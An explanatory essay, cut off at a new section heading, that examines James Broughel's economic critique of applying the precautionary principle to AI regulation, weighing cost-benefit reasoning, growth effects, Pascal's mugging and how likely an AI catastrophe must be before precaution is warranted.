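# James Broughel's critique of the precautionary principle as applied to artificial intelligence

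## Who Broughel is and what the precautionary principle says

James Broughel is an American economist who studies how regulation affects economic growth. Since 2023 he has argued that governments should not restrict artificial intelligence (AI) just because it might be dangerous. He is objecting to the precautionary principle, under which a government may restrict a possibly harmful activity before anyone has proved the harm. He argues that such restrictions hold back useful inventions and slow economic growth, and that some create new dangers.

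Broughel accepts some regulation of AI. In *Rules for Robots* (2023), his longest text on the subject, he expects that new rules will be necessary where existing law is inadequate and markets fail badly. He also accepts a precautionary approach to dangers that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, but he rejects precaution as the starting point for AI policy in general.

### Career and writings on AI

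Broughel studied economics at Hunter College and earned his doctorate at George Mason University. He then worked at George Mason's Mercatus Center, a research institute with a free-market outlook, where he specialised in regulatory institutions and cost-benefit analysis. There he wrote *Regulation and Economic Growth* and helped develop State RegData, an index for comparing regulation across US states. He left Mercatus to become a senior fellow for "innovation and dynamism" at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that campaigns against government barriers to economic freedom. In 2024 he was also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution. He has since left CEI, and by August 2025 he was a Senior Advisor in the Office for Fiscal and Regulatory Analysis at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration.

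AI is a small part of Broughel's output. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's profile of him lists work into 2025, mostly on environmental permits, federal risk assessment and presidential orders on regulation. He already did regulatory analysis for a living when he came to AI, and he draws on that background in *Rules for Robots*. His example of a good cost-benefit analysis is one he wrote with Michael Kotrous on the American response to the first wave of COVID-19. His example of a good risk assessment is a study he wrote with Andrew Baxter on the emergency COVID-19 rules for workplaces.

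Broughel's main texts on AI date from 2023 and 2024. The earliest is a Forbes column of 22 June 2023, *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*. A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives had just proposed a national commission on AI regulation, and Broughel warned that hindering firms such as Microsoft and Google would leave the technology to unknown and possibly far more dangerous developers. In a Forbes column on the economics of AI, published on 20 July 2023, he accused researchers of repeating the ethical mistakes of climate economics. CEI published *Rules for Robots*, a twenty-page paper, later that year. In 2024 he wrote a Forbes column, *California's SB 1047 Won't Address Existential Risks From AI*, about a state bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He commended its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, for a genuine concern with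 human welfare, but predicted that the bill would do almost nothing about the risk of extinction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

### The weak and the strong form of the principle

The precautionary principle has no single agreed wording. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds that all versions share the idea that "regulators should take steps to protect against potential harms", even when the causal chain is unclear and the harm may never occur. (The Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, quotes him in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, 2022.) The versions otherwise differ a great deal, so a critic who refutes one may not have refuted another.

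The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on environment and development in 1992. Under the wording reproduced by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This rules out one reason for delay, but it doesn't require a ban or specify who has to prove what. It also applies only when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible and the measures are in some sense worth their cost.

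Ethics Unwrapped takes its strong version of the principle from the Wingspread text, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in the late 1990s. Under that text, any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to call for precautionary measures, and the proponent of the activity "should bear the burden of proof". It includes neither of Rio's limits. The passage does not say what happens to a proponent who cannot prove the case. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, does say in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where it defines the principle as holding that governments should limit the technology "until proven safe". ITIF wrote that definition in order to attack it, but some legislators have endorsed something close to it. In *AI Regulators Are More Likely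 To Run Amok Than Is AI*, the libertarian magazine Reason describes a Hawaii bill on AI that invokes the principle by name and shifts the burden of proof to those who want to innovate.

Medicine has worked this way for decades. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has tested it extensively, in the laboratory and on people, and satisfied the Food and Drug Administration. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, uses this example in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). AEI also traces the European Union's AI Act to the principle, which has been in the EU's treaties since Maastricht in 1992. The Act requires testing and approval before applications it classes as high-risk reach the market, but only disclosure for others. AEI doubts that the approach carries over to large language models, and would rather regulate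 specific applications case by case. A trial can test a drug for its stated use, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so it is hard to say what would prove it safe.

Broughel does not separate the two forms. In *Rules for Robots* he sums up the principle as the view that it is better to be safe than sorry, which could describe either one. But he mostly criticizes the strong form. He asks for "extreme skepticism" towards any scheme in which firms need a "permission slip from the government" before they enter a market, which is the strong form in practice. His main charge, that the principle overlooks the risks of taking precautions, also fits Wingspread much better than Rio, because only the Rio sentence has a clause about cost.

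Someone on Broughel's side could answer that the Rio clause does little to limit costs. *Rules for Robots* itself distinguishes cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to reach an accepted goal, from cost-benefit analysis, which can also show that the goal is not worth reaching. If "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration has only the first meaning, a government could satisfy it with a ruinously expensive measure if every alternative cost more. This answer has some force, but it narrows Broughel's complaint to one about how well the weak form counts costs.

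### Wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing

The dispute arises because a regulator deciding under uncertainty can make two kinds of mistake, wrongly blocking something beneficial or wrongly allowing something harmful.

Take the drug regulator again, with invented numbers. A new heart drug will save 1,000 lives in its first year if it is sound. If it has a hidden defect it will cost 2,000 lives, and the chance of a defect is one in ten. Allowing the drug now carries an expected loss of 200 lives (a tenth of 2,000). Blocking it for a year carries an expected loss of 900 (nine tenths of 1,000). On these figures the regulator should allow it, even though the possible harm is twice the possible benefit. In general, if *p* is the chance of a defect, *H* the harm from a defective drug and *B* the benefit of a sound one, blocking is the better choice only when

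*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

which here means a chance of more than one in three. A regulator who follows the strong form pays no attention to this threshold. The drug stays off the market at one in ten, and at one in a hundred as well, until its maker has proved it safe. That amounts to setting *B* at zero.

The calculation is too simple, and it leaves out considerations on both sides. Blocking the drug for a year allows time for trials, from which the regulator learns whether the defect exists. If the regulator allows the drug and it is defective, it may cause fewer than 2,000 deaths, because the regulator can withdraw it at the first bad reports. The calculation also requires an estimate of *H*, and people dispute whether anyone can make one for the worst dangers of AI.

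The harm from approving a bad drug is also easier to notice than the harm from delaying a good one. Patients injured by a bad drug can be identified and can sue. Those who die while a good drug awaits approval look like ordinary heart patients, and newspapers don't blame the regulator for their deaths. An official who wants to stay out of trouble therefore has a reason to lean towards blocking drugs, regardless of which error harms more people.

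Broughel uses the statisticians' names for the errors, Type I and Type II, and takes the warning about them from Fred Smith, the founder of CEI. He applies it to costs as well as risks, since officials can mistake a benign risk for a dangerous one or a high cost for a low one, and the reverse. A Type I error means wrongly rejecting the starting assumption, so deciding which mistake to call Type I already involves taking a position on the burden of proof. Wrongly blocking a technology is the Type I error if the technology is assumed to be harmless, but wrongly allowing it is the Type I error if it is assumed to be dangerous until someone shows otherwise.

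Four more terms come up throughout Broughel's argument. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up when making a choice; in the example, it is the lives the blocked drug would have saved. Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's gains and losses in money terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of activities. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, civilisation-wide ruin, though in his column on SB 1047 Broughel uses the term for extinction alone.

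### Earlier critics, and what Broughel adds

Most of Broughel's basic objection is not new, and he credits earlier critics. Two of them come from CEI, his own think tank. Smith wrote the closing chapter of a 1997 CEI book on the Kyoto Protocol, the international climate agreement, and Broughel borrows its questions for judging large and uncertain dangers. Gregory Conko attacked the principle directly in a 2000 CEI paper, *Throwing Precaution to the Wind*. From outside CEI, Broughel cites the Harvard law professor Sunstein, whose 2003 article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* calls the principle incoherent because precautions carry risks too. Sunstein also attributes the principle's appeal to psychology. As Ethics Unwrapped summarises his explanation, people feel losses more keenly than gains they never received, and they trust what is natural more than what is new. Ethics Unwrapped agrees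 with much of this but concludes that "better safe than sorry" is not bad advice while experts are using the word "apocalypse".

Others had applied the objection to AI before Broughel did. In their 2019 report for ITIF, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin listed ten harms from precautionary AI policy, including slower and more expensive development, higher prices and a weaker position against China. They proposed an "innovation principle" instead, under which policymakers would assume that most new technologies do good and pose modest risks, and would add guardrails where necessary. They also counted a policy as precautionary if it was based on the view that AI is too dangerous without strict regulation, even if nobody had to prove anything safe. This definition is so broad that almost any demanding rule counts, and arguments against bans start to look like arguments against regulation in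 general. By 2022 the Technology Liberation Front was describing precaution in general as treating innovation as "guilty until proven innocent".

What Broughel adds is a procedure. Since 1993, under an executive order of President Clinton (Executive Order 12866), US federal agencies have had to justify major rules with an analysis of costs and benefits, and in 2003 the White House budget office issued detailed instructions for such analyses in a document with the title Circular A-4. Broughel condenses the two into four steps:

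1. Demonstrate that a problem exists, with evidence that it is severe or systemic and a tested theory of its cause.
2. Define the desired outcome, and the data that will show whether the policy is reaching it.
3. Enumerate alternative solutions, including no action, voluntary standards and the laws already in force.
4. Rank the alternatives by cost-benefit analysis, cost-effectiveness analysis or risk-risk analysis, which compares the risks a policy reduces with the risks it increases.

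His worked example for the third step is the safety of self-driving cars. He lists nine options, including doing nothing, liability law, performance standards, mandatory testing before deployment, and a federal database of incidents. An official who begins from the strong form of the principle has chosen mandatory testing before comparing the options. This objection is more practical than the charge of incoherence, and it applies even to someone who thinks testing will turn out to be the best option.

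Broughel presents the steps as settled good practice, though he concedes that agencies follow them inconsistently. He also wants Congress and international bodies, which the executive order does not bind, to follow them.

Broughel places the burden of proof on whoever advocates "preemptive regulation", which reverses the Wingspread rule. The first step of his procedure also conflicts with the weak form of the principle. Under the Rio wording, a government could require safety tests of a new AI model because of a plausible but undemonstrated danger, provided the danger was grave and the tests were cost-effective. Under Broughel's procedure, the same government would first need evidence that the problem was real. Discussing the proposed AI commission, he suggests waiting for risks to emerge and dealing with them then. He adds that this "may not work for existential risks", although he presumes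 that there would be early signs of trouble.

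## What precaution costs: lost benefits, new risks and slower growth

### Why no option is simply safe

Broughel's argument starts from opportunity cost. When a government blocks or delays a technology, people go without its benefits. Often they lose only money or convenience, but when the technology is a medicine or a diagnostic tool, some may die. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel describes the loss of innovation that "could improve welfare and even save lives" as the obvious risk of regulating AI.

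If restrictions can also kill, an official cannot decide what to do just by trying to avoid possible harm. Sunstein calls the precautionary principle incoherent for this reason. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that reads scans. The system may miss tumours that a radiologist would have caught, so the strong form of the principle requires the hospital to wait until the maker proves it safe. But radiologists also miss tumours, including some the system would have caught, and nobody has proved that waiting is safe. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both installing the system and doing without it. People who rely on the principle avoid this contradiction by considering only one of the dangers, usually the newer one, and nothing in the principle justifies that choice.

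The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* records the same criticism, that precaution can have a "paralysing effect" on decisions. The OECD also collects examples of ways to reduce the conflict between precaution and innovation.

Defenders of precaution can offer a tie-breaker, that officials should worry most about irreversible losses, but its use is limited because delay can also cause such losses. An escaped pathogen can't be recalled, and patients who die because a hospital installs a scanner a year late can't be brought back either. The tie-breaker works only when one irreversible loss is far bigger than the other. To know that, officials have to estimate both, which is already most of what Broughel asks them to do.

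### Golden rice

Broughel's example of harm caused by precaution is golden rice, a genetically engineered rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Broughel blames European regulation of genetically modified crops for delaying the rice. He cites estimates from Ed Regis's 2019 book *Golden Rice* that the delay lasted as long as ten years, and he attributes the loss of "countless lives" to it.

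Ten years is the high end of the range, and the cause is disputed. In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued that activists and regulators were not the main obstacle, because golden rice had not yet succeeded in the test plots of Philippine breeding institutes. The version its inventors announced in 2000 contained very little beta-carotene. A much richer version followed in 2005, and breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading candidate yielded less than the ordinary variety. European rules also don't govern planting in the Philippines, so their effect there has to be indirect, such as through exporters who fear losing European customers.

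The two explanations overlap, though. Regulators usually approve one specific genetic insertion at a time, so a breeder who starts again with a different insertion must also pay to redo much of the safety file. The crop's later history supports Broughel's argument more clearly than the example he chose. The Philippines approved golden rice for commercial growing in 2021, but in 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit until the responsible agencies could submit proof of safety. The ruling applied the strong form of the principle to a known product meant to prevent a known disease. Estimating the lives lost would still require knowing how many farmers would have planted the rice and how many deficient children would have eaten it.

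### Slower growth

Before he turned to AI, Broughel mostly studied the effect of regulation on economic growth, a more diffuse cost than those tied to a single product such as golden rice. Agencies add rules faster than they repeal them. As the rules pile up, starting a firm or bringing in a new method gets harder, so fewer people try, and output grows more slowly. In *Regulation and Economic Growth*, Broughel (2017) stresses how much small differences in growth rates matter once they compound. In his table, an income of $100 that grows by 1% a year reaches $164 after fifty years, while one that grows by 3% reaches $438.

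A smaller gap is more realistic for a single area of policy. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy with an output of 100 would grow by 2.0% a year without a set of rules and by 1.8% with them. After one year the difference in output is 0.2, which is too small for people to notice. After thirty years output is 181 without the rules and 171 with them, or nearly 6% lower.

The result depends on the rules slowing growth every year for thirty years. If they slow it for only five years, while firms learn to comply, and growth then returns to 2.0%, output after thirty years is 179. Economists call the first case a growth effect and the second a level effect, and the two lead to very different views of how much a regulation matters. Broughel warns in the book that many causes of growth are still disputed or not understood.

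Some estimates of the growth effect are very large. Coffey and McLaughlin, using counts of US federal regulations, calculated that the accumulation of rules since 1980 had reduced growth by about 0.8% a year. They estimated that the American economy would have been nearly 25% larger in 2012, or about $13,000 per person, if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. This is an economic model's prediction, which cannot be checked by observation. It also covers only the costs of regulation, and many of the rules since 1980 were meant to provide benefits that output does not measure, such as cleaner air.

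Broughel reviews the evidence more carefully in *The Impact of Economic Regulation on Growth* (Broughel and Hahn, 2020). He and Hahn collected 101 studies and kept the 25 that appeared in peer-reviewed journals and directly measured growth or productivity across countries. Most of the 25 found that regulation slows growth. One study of 135 countries found that moving from the most burdensome quarter of business regulation to the least was associated with 2.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Two studies found benefits from employment protection, though one found them only at low levels of protection.

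Broughel and Hahn list several weaknesses in this literature. The indices of regulation are crude, and they don't measure how strictly governments enforce the rules. Six of the eight studies that used World Bank data compared countries at a single point in time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of regulation from other differences between countries. Journals may also prefer to publish papers that find an effect. Broughel and Hahn think these problems weaken their conclusion "somewhat" without overturning it, which seems fair for the kind of regulation they studied.

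The survey is hard to apply to AI because it covers economic regulation, meaning controls on prices, market entry, and hiring and firing. Rules on health, safety and the environment are social regulation, on which Broughel and Hahn say more research is needed. Most AI safety proposals are social regulation in purpose, but the line is not sharp. Broughel and Hahn point out that drug approval also keeps firms out of a market, and by that reasoning a licence to train AI models would be an entry barrier. A duty to publish test results or report accidents looks much less like the rules in the 25 studies.

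*Regulation and Growth*, a newer OECD working paper, estimates that deregulating energy, transport and communications between 1980 and 2023 raised labour productivity across the OECD by about 5% in total. The 0.2-point gap in the illustration above adds up to slightly more than that over thirty years. To produce that gap, AI rules would have to cause a loss about as large as the gain from four decades of reform in three basic industries. That is possible only if AI is going to matter a great deal to the economy.

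### How large the benefits of AI are

In the introduction to *Rules for Robots*, Broughel calls the benefits of AI "immense" and mentions healthcare, education and finance, but he does not put a figure on them there. He needs one for his argument, because the opportunity cost of a restriction equals the benefits it prevents.

The figure depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose AI lets a software firm's programmers write twice as much code, but the firm releases only a fifth more software. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it, and AI may speed up those jobs less than it speeds up coding.

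AI has doubled the amount of code the firm produces but increased its releases by only 20%, and the benefit is smaller still if few customers want the extra programs. An estimate of the benefits lost to an AI restriction should therefore count finished products that people use.

An estimate of a restriction's cost should also count only what the restriction takes away. If a rule delays the next model by six months, society loses only the extra value that model would have added over existing ones during that time. If, again for illustration, a new generation of models would raise national output by 1%, a six-month delay would cost half a percent of one year's output. For the United States, with an annual output of around $30 trillion, that is about $150 billion, a very large loss if the rule prevents no harm. The loss compounds only if the delay also slows later discoveries, as it might if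 AI is doing much of the research.

### Turning money into deaths

Lower income can also shorten lives, because people spend part of their income on staying healthy. Risk-risk analysis includes this effect among the risks a policy creates. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel gives the example of costly rules that raise energy prices and so harm people's health.

Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimate how much spending it takes to cause one death. They begin with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group of people will pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk, the value is $10 million. People should then go on buying safety for themselves until saving one more life costs them about $10 million. Now suppose that for every dollar of income they lose, they cut their health spending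 by ten cents. A loss of $100 million reduces health spending by $10 million, and one more person dies. In general,

cost per additional death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each lost dollar that comes out of health spending

The round figures of $10 million and ten cents give a result close to the published estimates. Broughel and Viscusi estimated $99.3 million in 2017. Their 2021 update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, gives a midpoint of $108.5 million in 2019 dollars and a range of about $83 million to $134 million. A regulation that costs more than this per life saved can be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

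In 1992 the White House budget office used a rough version of the argument that lost income causes deaths to hold up a workplace rule on air contaminants. Congress called two of the office's analysts to testify, and the General Accounting Office objected that a correlation between income and death rates does not prove causation. Broughel and Viscusi cite evidence on both sides. One study found that death rates fell 2% four or more years after a casino opened in a county, while a study of Swedish lottery winners found no effect of wealth on adult mortality. They answer that the studies finding no effect mostly cover short periods or look only at adults, and they prefer to use theory to estimate how much lost income leads to one death. The theory avoids the problem of correlation by assuming that people's last dollar of health spending buys as much survival as they think it does. If much of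 that spending is wasted, cutting it causes fewer deaths, and the true cost per death is higher.

The mortality test is more lenient than an ordinary cost-benefit test. A rule that costs $50 million per life saved passes the mortality test easily but fails a cost-benefit test that values a life at $10 million. Broughel and Viscusi found that nine recent air pollution rules passed the mortality test on the Environmental Protection Agency's average estimates, though they doubted those estimates. They also report an earlier study of 24 federal rules in which most increased deaths but the 24 together reduced them.

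Nobody has run the test on a major AI rule, but the arithmetic is simple. By the 2021 midpoint estimate, a rule that costs $10 billion causes about 92 deaths, so it must prevent more than 92 to be worthwhile. For a rule on medical chatbots, that standard is demanding and could be checked. A rule against human extinction would meet it very easily, because with eight billion people alive, it only has to lower the chance of extinction by one in 87 million. This leads to the problem Broughel calls Pascal's mugging.

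Broughel's methods can favour restriction even in an ordinary case. The cost-benefit study he offers as a model, published with Michael Kotrous in 2021, covers the business closures and stay-at-home orders of early 2020, which were among the most drastic restrictions in American history. They compared these policies with a situation in which only infected and vulnerable people took precautions. They estimated the benefits at about $630 billion to $765 billion, far more than the lost output of about $215 billion to $330 billion.

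Suppression came out ahead even though the main estimate measured benefits by their effect on production, which tends to give a low value to the lives of old people. Broughel and Kotrous also tried other ways of valuing deaths and got the same result. In *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), Viscusi had already defended the standard method against Broughel's claim that it overstates the benefit of saving lives. He recalled that the older practice of counting lost earnings and medical costs had produced figures that were much too low. However, the virus was already killing people when the orders began, so officials did not have to show that a problem existed, even though they were uncertain how deadly it was. They would have to show that the worst dangers of AI exist.

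### Who has to prove what

Broughel's four-step procedure begins with strict requirements for showing that a problem exists. If a regulator says that AI-generated misinformation affected an election, Broughel wants more evidence of that effect than a few isolated examples. If a facial recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often than others, he wants the regulator to look for the cause, perhaps unrepresentative training data, before ordering auditors to correct the errors one by one. These requirements are sensible when the problem is already happening.

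After defining the outcome, the regulator has to set interim milestones and then back each alternative with a theory and empirical evidence. Doing nothing is the baseline for judging the others. The regulator ranks the alternatives only after these steps. A regulator who lacks evidence at any stage has to stop, and the technology goes ahead. Broughel and Hahn say the burden of proof for economic regulation should lie with policymakers.

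A demand for proof of harm favours one of the two errors, and the strong form of precaution favours the other. The heart drug from the previous section saves 1,000 lives if it is sound and kills 2,000 people if it is defective. Suppose the evidence now suggests an even chance of a defect. A regulator who waits for proof allows the drug, at an expected loss of 1,000 lives, while blocking it would forgo an expected 500. Waiting for proof leaves out how bad a defective drug would be, just as the strong form of precaution leaves out the benefit of a sound one.

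Broughel could reply that he asks for evidence, not certainty, and that he tells regulators to acknowledge uncertainty and quantify it where they can. If so, regulators should include the chance of harm in the ranking with the other costs and benefits, and his first step should not let them end the analysis before they get to the ranking.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, shows what it looks like to count both errors from the start. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, argues that precaution and its rival, the innovation principle, are compatible as long as both are in their weak forms. The model comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to decide when a noisy reading should trigger an alarm. With *p*, *H* and *B* again standing for the chance of harm, its size and the benefit of a sound product, a regulator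 should block the product when

strength of the evidence > ((1 − *p*) × *B*) ÷ (*p* × *H*)

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be to turn up if the product were harmful than if it were harmless. For the heart drug, with its original one-in-ten chance of a defect, the right-hand side is 900 ÷ 200, or 4.5. A test result that is five times as likely with a defective drug as with a sound one is enough to block it, though it falls far short of proof.

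*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* shows that both principles are extreme cases of this rule. When the possible harm is enormous relative to the benefit, the threshold for blocking a product is so low that the regulator should block it at once. When the benefit is far larger than the expected harm, the regulator should allow the product at once. In between, Kaivanto recommends a "wait-and-monitor" policy, which is close to Broughel's advice to let most AI risks emerge and then deal with them. But Broughel starts with a presumption against regulating, while in Kaivanto's model the starting point depends on the size of the harm and benefit.

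Kaivanto suggests regulatory sandboxes, which are trials with real users under official supervision. They are limited in time and scale, so a mistake does little harm while the regulator learns. Broughel is unenthusiastic about them because he thinks they relieve heavy regulation where it exists, but add costs and reduce consumers' choices where there was no regulation before. Kaivanto thinks they suit specific applications of general-purpose models but not the models themselves. A hospital can try out a scan-reading tool on a few hundred patients, but it is much harder to hold a small trial of a model that people can use for almost any purpose.

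## When the danger is catastrophic: prevention, resilience and the exceptions he allows

Broughel concedes that ranking policies by their costs and benefits becomes difficult when the possible harm is human extinction. He adds a framework for that case from Fred Smith's 1997 essay on the Kyoto climate treaty, and he names some situations where he thinks precaution is right.

### Three questions from the Kyoto debate

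In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel asks whether AGI is scientifically feasible, how bad the risk from it would be, and whether a policy could remove that risk at an acceptable cost. He classes the risk as existential, moderate or benign. It counts as existential only if somebody demonstrates that widespread and irreversible harm could occur and is "relatively likely under certain conditions". A 1% chance of extinction might not qualify, although most people would call it an existential risk.

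After answering these questions, officials choose between two responses, which Smith called insurance options. Prevention means top-down restriction, such as licensing, bans or surveillance. Resilience means relying on markets and greater wealth to cope with the danger. Broughel argues that prevention tends to leave society poorer, while resilience leaves it richer and so able to deal with more kinds of danger. He adds that prevention is sometimes more effective.

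In his 1997 *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment, House Committee on Science*, Smith illustrated resilience with tropical storms. Similar storms strike Florida and Bangladesh, but far fewer people die in Florida, because Americans get early warnings, own cars and can afford to leave and rebuild. Wealth saves lives there partly through government, since a federal agency issues the hurricane warnings. Survivors of a storm can also prepare better for the next one. Nobody would be left to recover from extinction, so resilience would have to work beforehand, for example through spending on safety research or on defences against engineered viruses.

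Broughel also claims that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target without ever joining the treaty, but it missed by a wide margin. The treaty would have required American emissions to average 7% below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012, and the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory put them about 5% above that level in 2012.

### Counting the scenarios

Broughel combines the possible answers to his three questions into eight scenarios.

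| Is AGI feasible? | How bad is the risk? | Can policy fix it? | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at high cost | Either |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at low cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at high cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at low cost | Either |
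| Yes | Benign | Nothing to fix | Resilience |

Resilience wins four scenarios and prevention wins none, so Broughel concludes that resilience "should be the default".

But resilience wins only where prevention could not help, because there is no AGI, AGI is harmless or the policy can't work. Those rows don't show what a government should do about a real danger when it has a workable policy, and Broughel leaves open all four rows that cover that situation. The score also depends on how he divides the rows. If he had not separated high cost from low cost, resilience would have won four of six rows, and if he had added a medium-cost category, it would have won four of ten.

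Counting rows also ignores how likely each one is and how much is at stake. A homeowner might list four possibilities for the coming year: no fire, a fire that goes out by itself, a fire that ruins a carpet, and a fire that destroys the house. Many people sensibly buy insurance even though it may be worth having in only one of these cases.

Smith avoided this mistake. He told Congress to estimate the likelihood and consequences of each error and compare the expected costs. If the estimates were too weak, officials could wait for better information, as long as waiting cost less than the information was worth. His procedure was sound, but his own estimates were poor. He thought it "highly likely" that people were not significantly affecting the climate, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now calls human influence unequivocal.

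Prevention is clearly better in one of the rows Broughel leaves open, where extinction is relatively likely and a policy can prevent it at low cost. He hesitates because restrictions might hold back responsible developers and so help malicious ones. But a restriction that did so would not have achieved the desired outcome at low cost, so it would belong in a different row.

The row in which AGI is impossible has become much less plausible since 2023, when Broughel could fairly list the feasibility of AGI as an open question. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A month later METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models usually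 match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks. These results don't amount to AGI, which must cover a wide range of activities, and people can still disagree about when it will arrive, but it is now much harder to maintain that nobody can ever build it.

Without the row for the impossible case, resilience is the better choice in three of seven rows. That count is no more informative than four of eight. But the probability assigned to the impossible case now has to go to the other seven rows, and Broughel gives no default answer for four of them beyond the count.

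His better argument for his default is what he calls a presumption of liberty. When prevention cannot work, or costs about the same as resilience, he thinks the government should respect citizens' rights and leave them alone. This is a reasonable way to break ties, but it doesn't settle cases where one response has a much larger expected loss than the other.

### Pascal's mugging

Putting in probabilities and stakes creates its own problem. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version of a well-known thought experiment, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Broughel sees the same trick in the argument that any sacrifice is worth making if it reduces even the remotest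 chance of the end of humanity.

Suppose, for illustration, that a policy costs 1% of one year's output, and that extinction would be a loss of 100 years' output. The policy breaks even when

reduction in risk = cost ÷ loss = 0.01 ÷ 100 = 1 in 10,000

If someone values the loss from extinction at 10,000 years' output, because future generations count too, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million can be enough to justify a costly policy. Nobody can measure that chance so finely, so an advocate can justify almost any policy by claiming a tiny effect that no one can check.

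However, a policy that reduces a risk by only a tiny amount may still address a large risk. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99% also breaks even in this example. Its supporters have to show that it works, but the danger they want to reduce is not remote.

Broughel proposes relying less on the cost-benefit calculation and requiring evidence that the problem exists and that the remedy will work. He thinks this answers most such arguments. Where it doesn't, he accepts there may be good reasons to spend a lot. He also suggests cost-effectiveness analysis for existential risks, because it doesn't require putting a value on the disaster.

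The requirement rules out the mugger's claim, which has no evidence behind it. It is harder to apply to a danger that has never occurred. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they did calculations, which indicated that it would not happen. If the calculations had indicated otherwise, that would have been reason enough to cancel the test. Broughel wants advocates to demonstrate the problem "empirically". His rule is workable if that includes calculations and laboratory experiments on AI models, but no extinction risk could meet it if he means harm that has already happened.

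### How likely a disaster has to be

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped lead Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before people take it seriously. Emergency rooms, for example, investigate many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than investigating a false alarm. Criminal courts lean the other way and acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting the innocent.

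Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the seals in its booster rockets could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Since AI could endanger eight billion people, Price suggests a stricter comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

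Nobody could prove a new AI model to be that safe, so making Price's figure a condition for release would amount to the strong form of the precautionary principle. The figure is more useful for deciding which warnings deserve attention, which is the purpose Price mainly has in mind. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Broughel cites the same editorial but does not go that far, and he agrees that existential risks deserve careful evaluation. While the evidence is incomplete, Price puts the burden of proof on people who would set the danger aside, whereas Broughel puts it on people who would regulate.

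Without a lower limit on probability, Price's rule would again require decision-makers to take the mugger's promise seriously. He doesn't set a limit, but he advises them to listen to people with relevant expertise, which partly addresses this problem. Broughel attributes much of the concern about extinction to "a fringe of the AI community". In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and the researchers have no record of forecasting such events correctly. But a risk that so many specialists put at several per cent is more credible than the mugger's promise.

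Proof may also come too late. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024), which criticises SB 1047, summarises the supporters' view that governments must either regulate too early or wait until the worst risks appear, when nothing will help. Broughel replies that early signs will presumably come first. That is enough only if officials accept the signs as evidence and the signs appear well before the disaster, because legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. By then, ChatGPT had appeared and changed what legislators thought they were regulating.

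Kaivanto's rule, which makes the evidence needed depend on the stakes, works better here than assigning the whole burden of proof to one side. A duty to report accidents costs little, so a plausible danger can justify it. A ban on new models could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so its supporters should need a much stronger case.

### What risk is worth taking for growth

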